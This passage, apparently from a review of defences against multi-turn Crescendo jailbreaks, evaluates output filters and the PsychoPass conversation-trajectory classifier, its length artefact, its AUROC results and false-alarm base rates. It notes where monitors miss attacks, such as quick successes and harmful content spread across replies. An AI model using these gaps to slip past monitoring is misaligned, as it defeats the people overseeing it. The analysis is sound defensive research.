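An output filter can block content after the model has written it. In the original manual experiments, the filter caught two of Gemini Pro's ten results, the drug recipe and the sex scene, and let the other eight through. These cases come without a false-alarm rate, so they show only that an output filter sometimes helps.

Russinovich and colleagues recommend filtering both inputs and outputs, but they warn that some content, especially misinformation, is hard to recognise. Four of the eight results that got through were persuasive writing on disputed or hateful themes, which is hard to distinguish from legitimate argument by its wording. They also advise filter designers to assume that the model can produce such content without a deliberate jailbreak. This is sensible, because a filter that checks the text itself does not need to detect the attack that produced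 it.

This works when the restricted content appears in a single reply. In the tutoring example, the last reply contains only linking sentences and a title, so a filter has to process the whole conversation to detect that the assistant has written an essay.

### Profiling the whole conversation

*PsychoPass* tries to predict whether an attack will succeed by tracking the course of the conversation. The program turns each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar wording or meaning become nearby points in space. The conversation is then a path through those points. The program measures how long the path is, how direct it is, whether it returns near earlier points, and when it changes suddenly. A simple classifier makes the prediction from these measurements.

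The researchers generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models, and 69.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded. They scored the classifier with AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

The classifier initially scored 0.99, but this was almost entirely an artefact of conversation length. Failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average, so the classifier could tell them apart by length alone. Removing the number of turns from its inputs made no difference, because the length of the path gave the same information. The researchers found this problem themselves and recommend that others check for it.

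They then kept only the conversations with at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. In the best configuration, the classifier caught 68 per cent of the successful attacks, and 32 per cent of the conversations it flagged were successful attacks. Since 21.9 per cent of all these conversations were successful attacks, it must also have flagged about 40 per cent of the failed ones.

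This fairer test leaves out most of the successful attacks. About 5,240 of the original attacks succeeded, but only about 640 of those lasted six turns or more. The test therefore excludes the quick successes, which give a monitor the least time to react.

On the six-turn conversations, some of the signal appeared early, with profiling reaching an AUROC of 0.61 after two turns and 0.67 after five. Llama Guard 4, Meta's classifier for harmful content, scored 0.49 on the first four turns, no better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content that is already present, and early in an escalation there may be none. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest using the two methods together. Profiling would add little computation, since a version based on word frequencies worked as well as one that needed a large embedding model.

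A bigger obstacle to practical use is that every conversation in the study was an attack, so the classifier learned to tell successful attacks from failed ones. An operator needs to tell attacks from harmless conversations, such as a pupil asking for help with homework, and would hardly count an alarm on a failed attack as a mistake. *PsychoPass* does not report how often the classifier flags harmless conversations.

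That missing figure could decide whether a monitor is usable. If a share p of conversations are successful attacks, and the monitor flags a share r of those and a share f of all other conversations, then:

share of alarms that are correct = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a successful attack and the monitor catches 68 per cent of them. If the monitor also flagged 40 per cent of all other conversations, as it did with the failed attacks, only about one alarm in 590 would be correct. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, only about one alarm in 16 would be correct. A human team could not review that many alarms on a busy service, and blocking every flagged chat would turn away far more ordinary users than attackers.

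The study by Husieva and Alvarez comes closer to what an operator needs because it compared attacks with harmless conversations, but it analysed activations in small models and did not test a working monitor. For products, the Microsoft team that studied circuit breakers recommends that researchers next examine constitutional classifiers, which are trained filters for a model's inputs and outputs, as a defence against multi-turn attacks.
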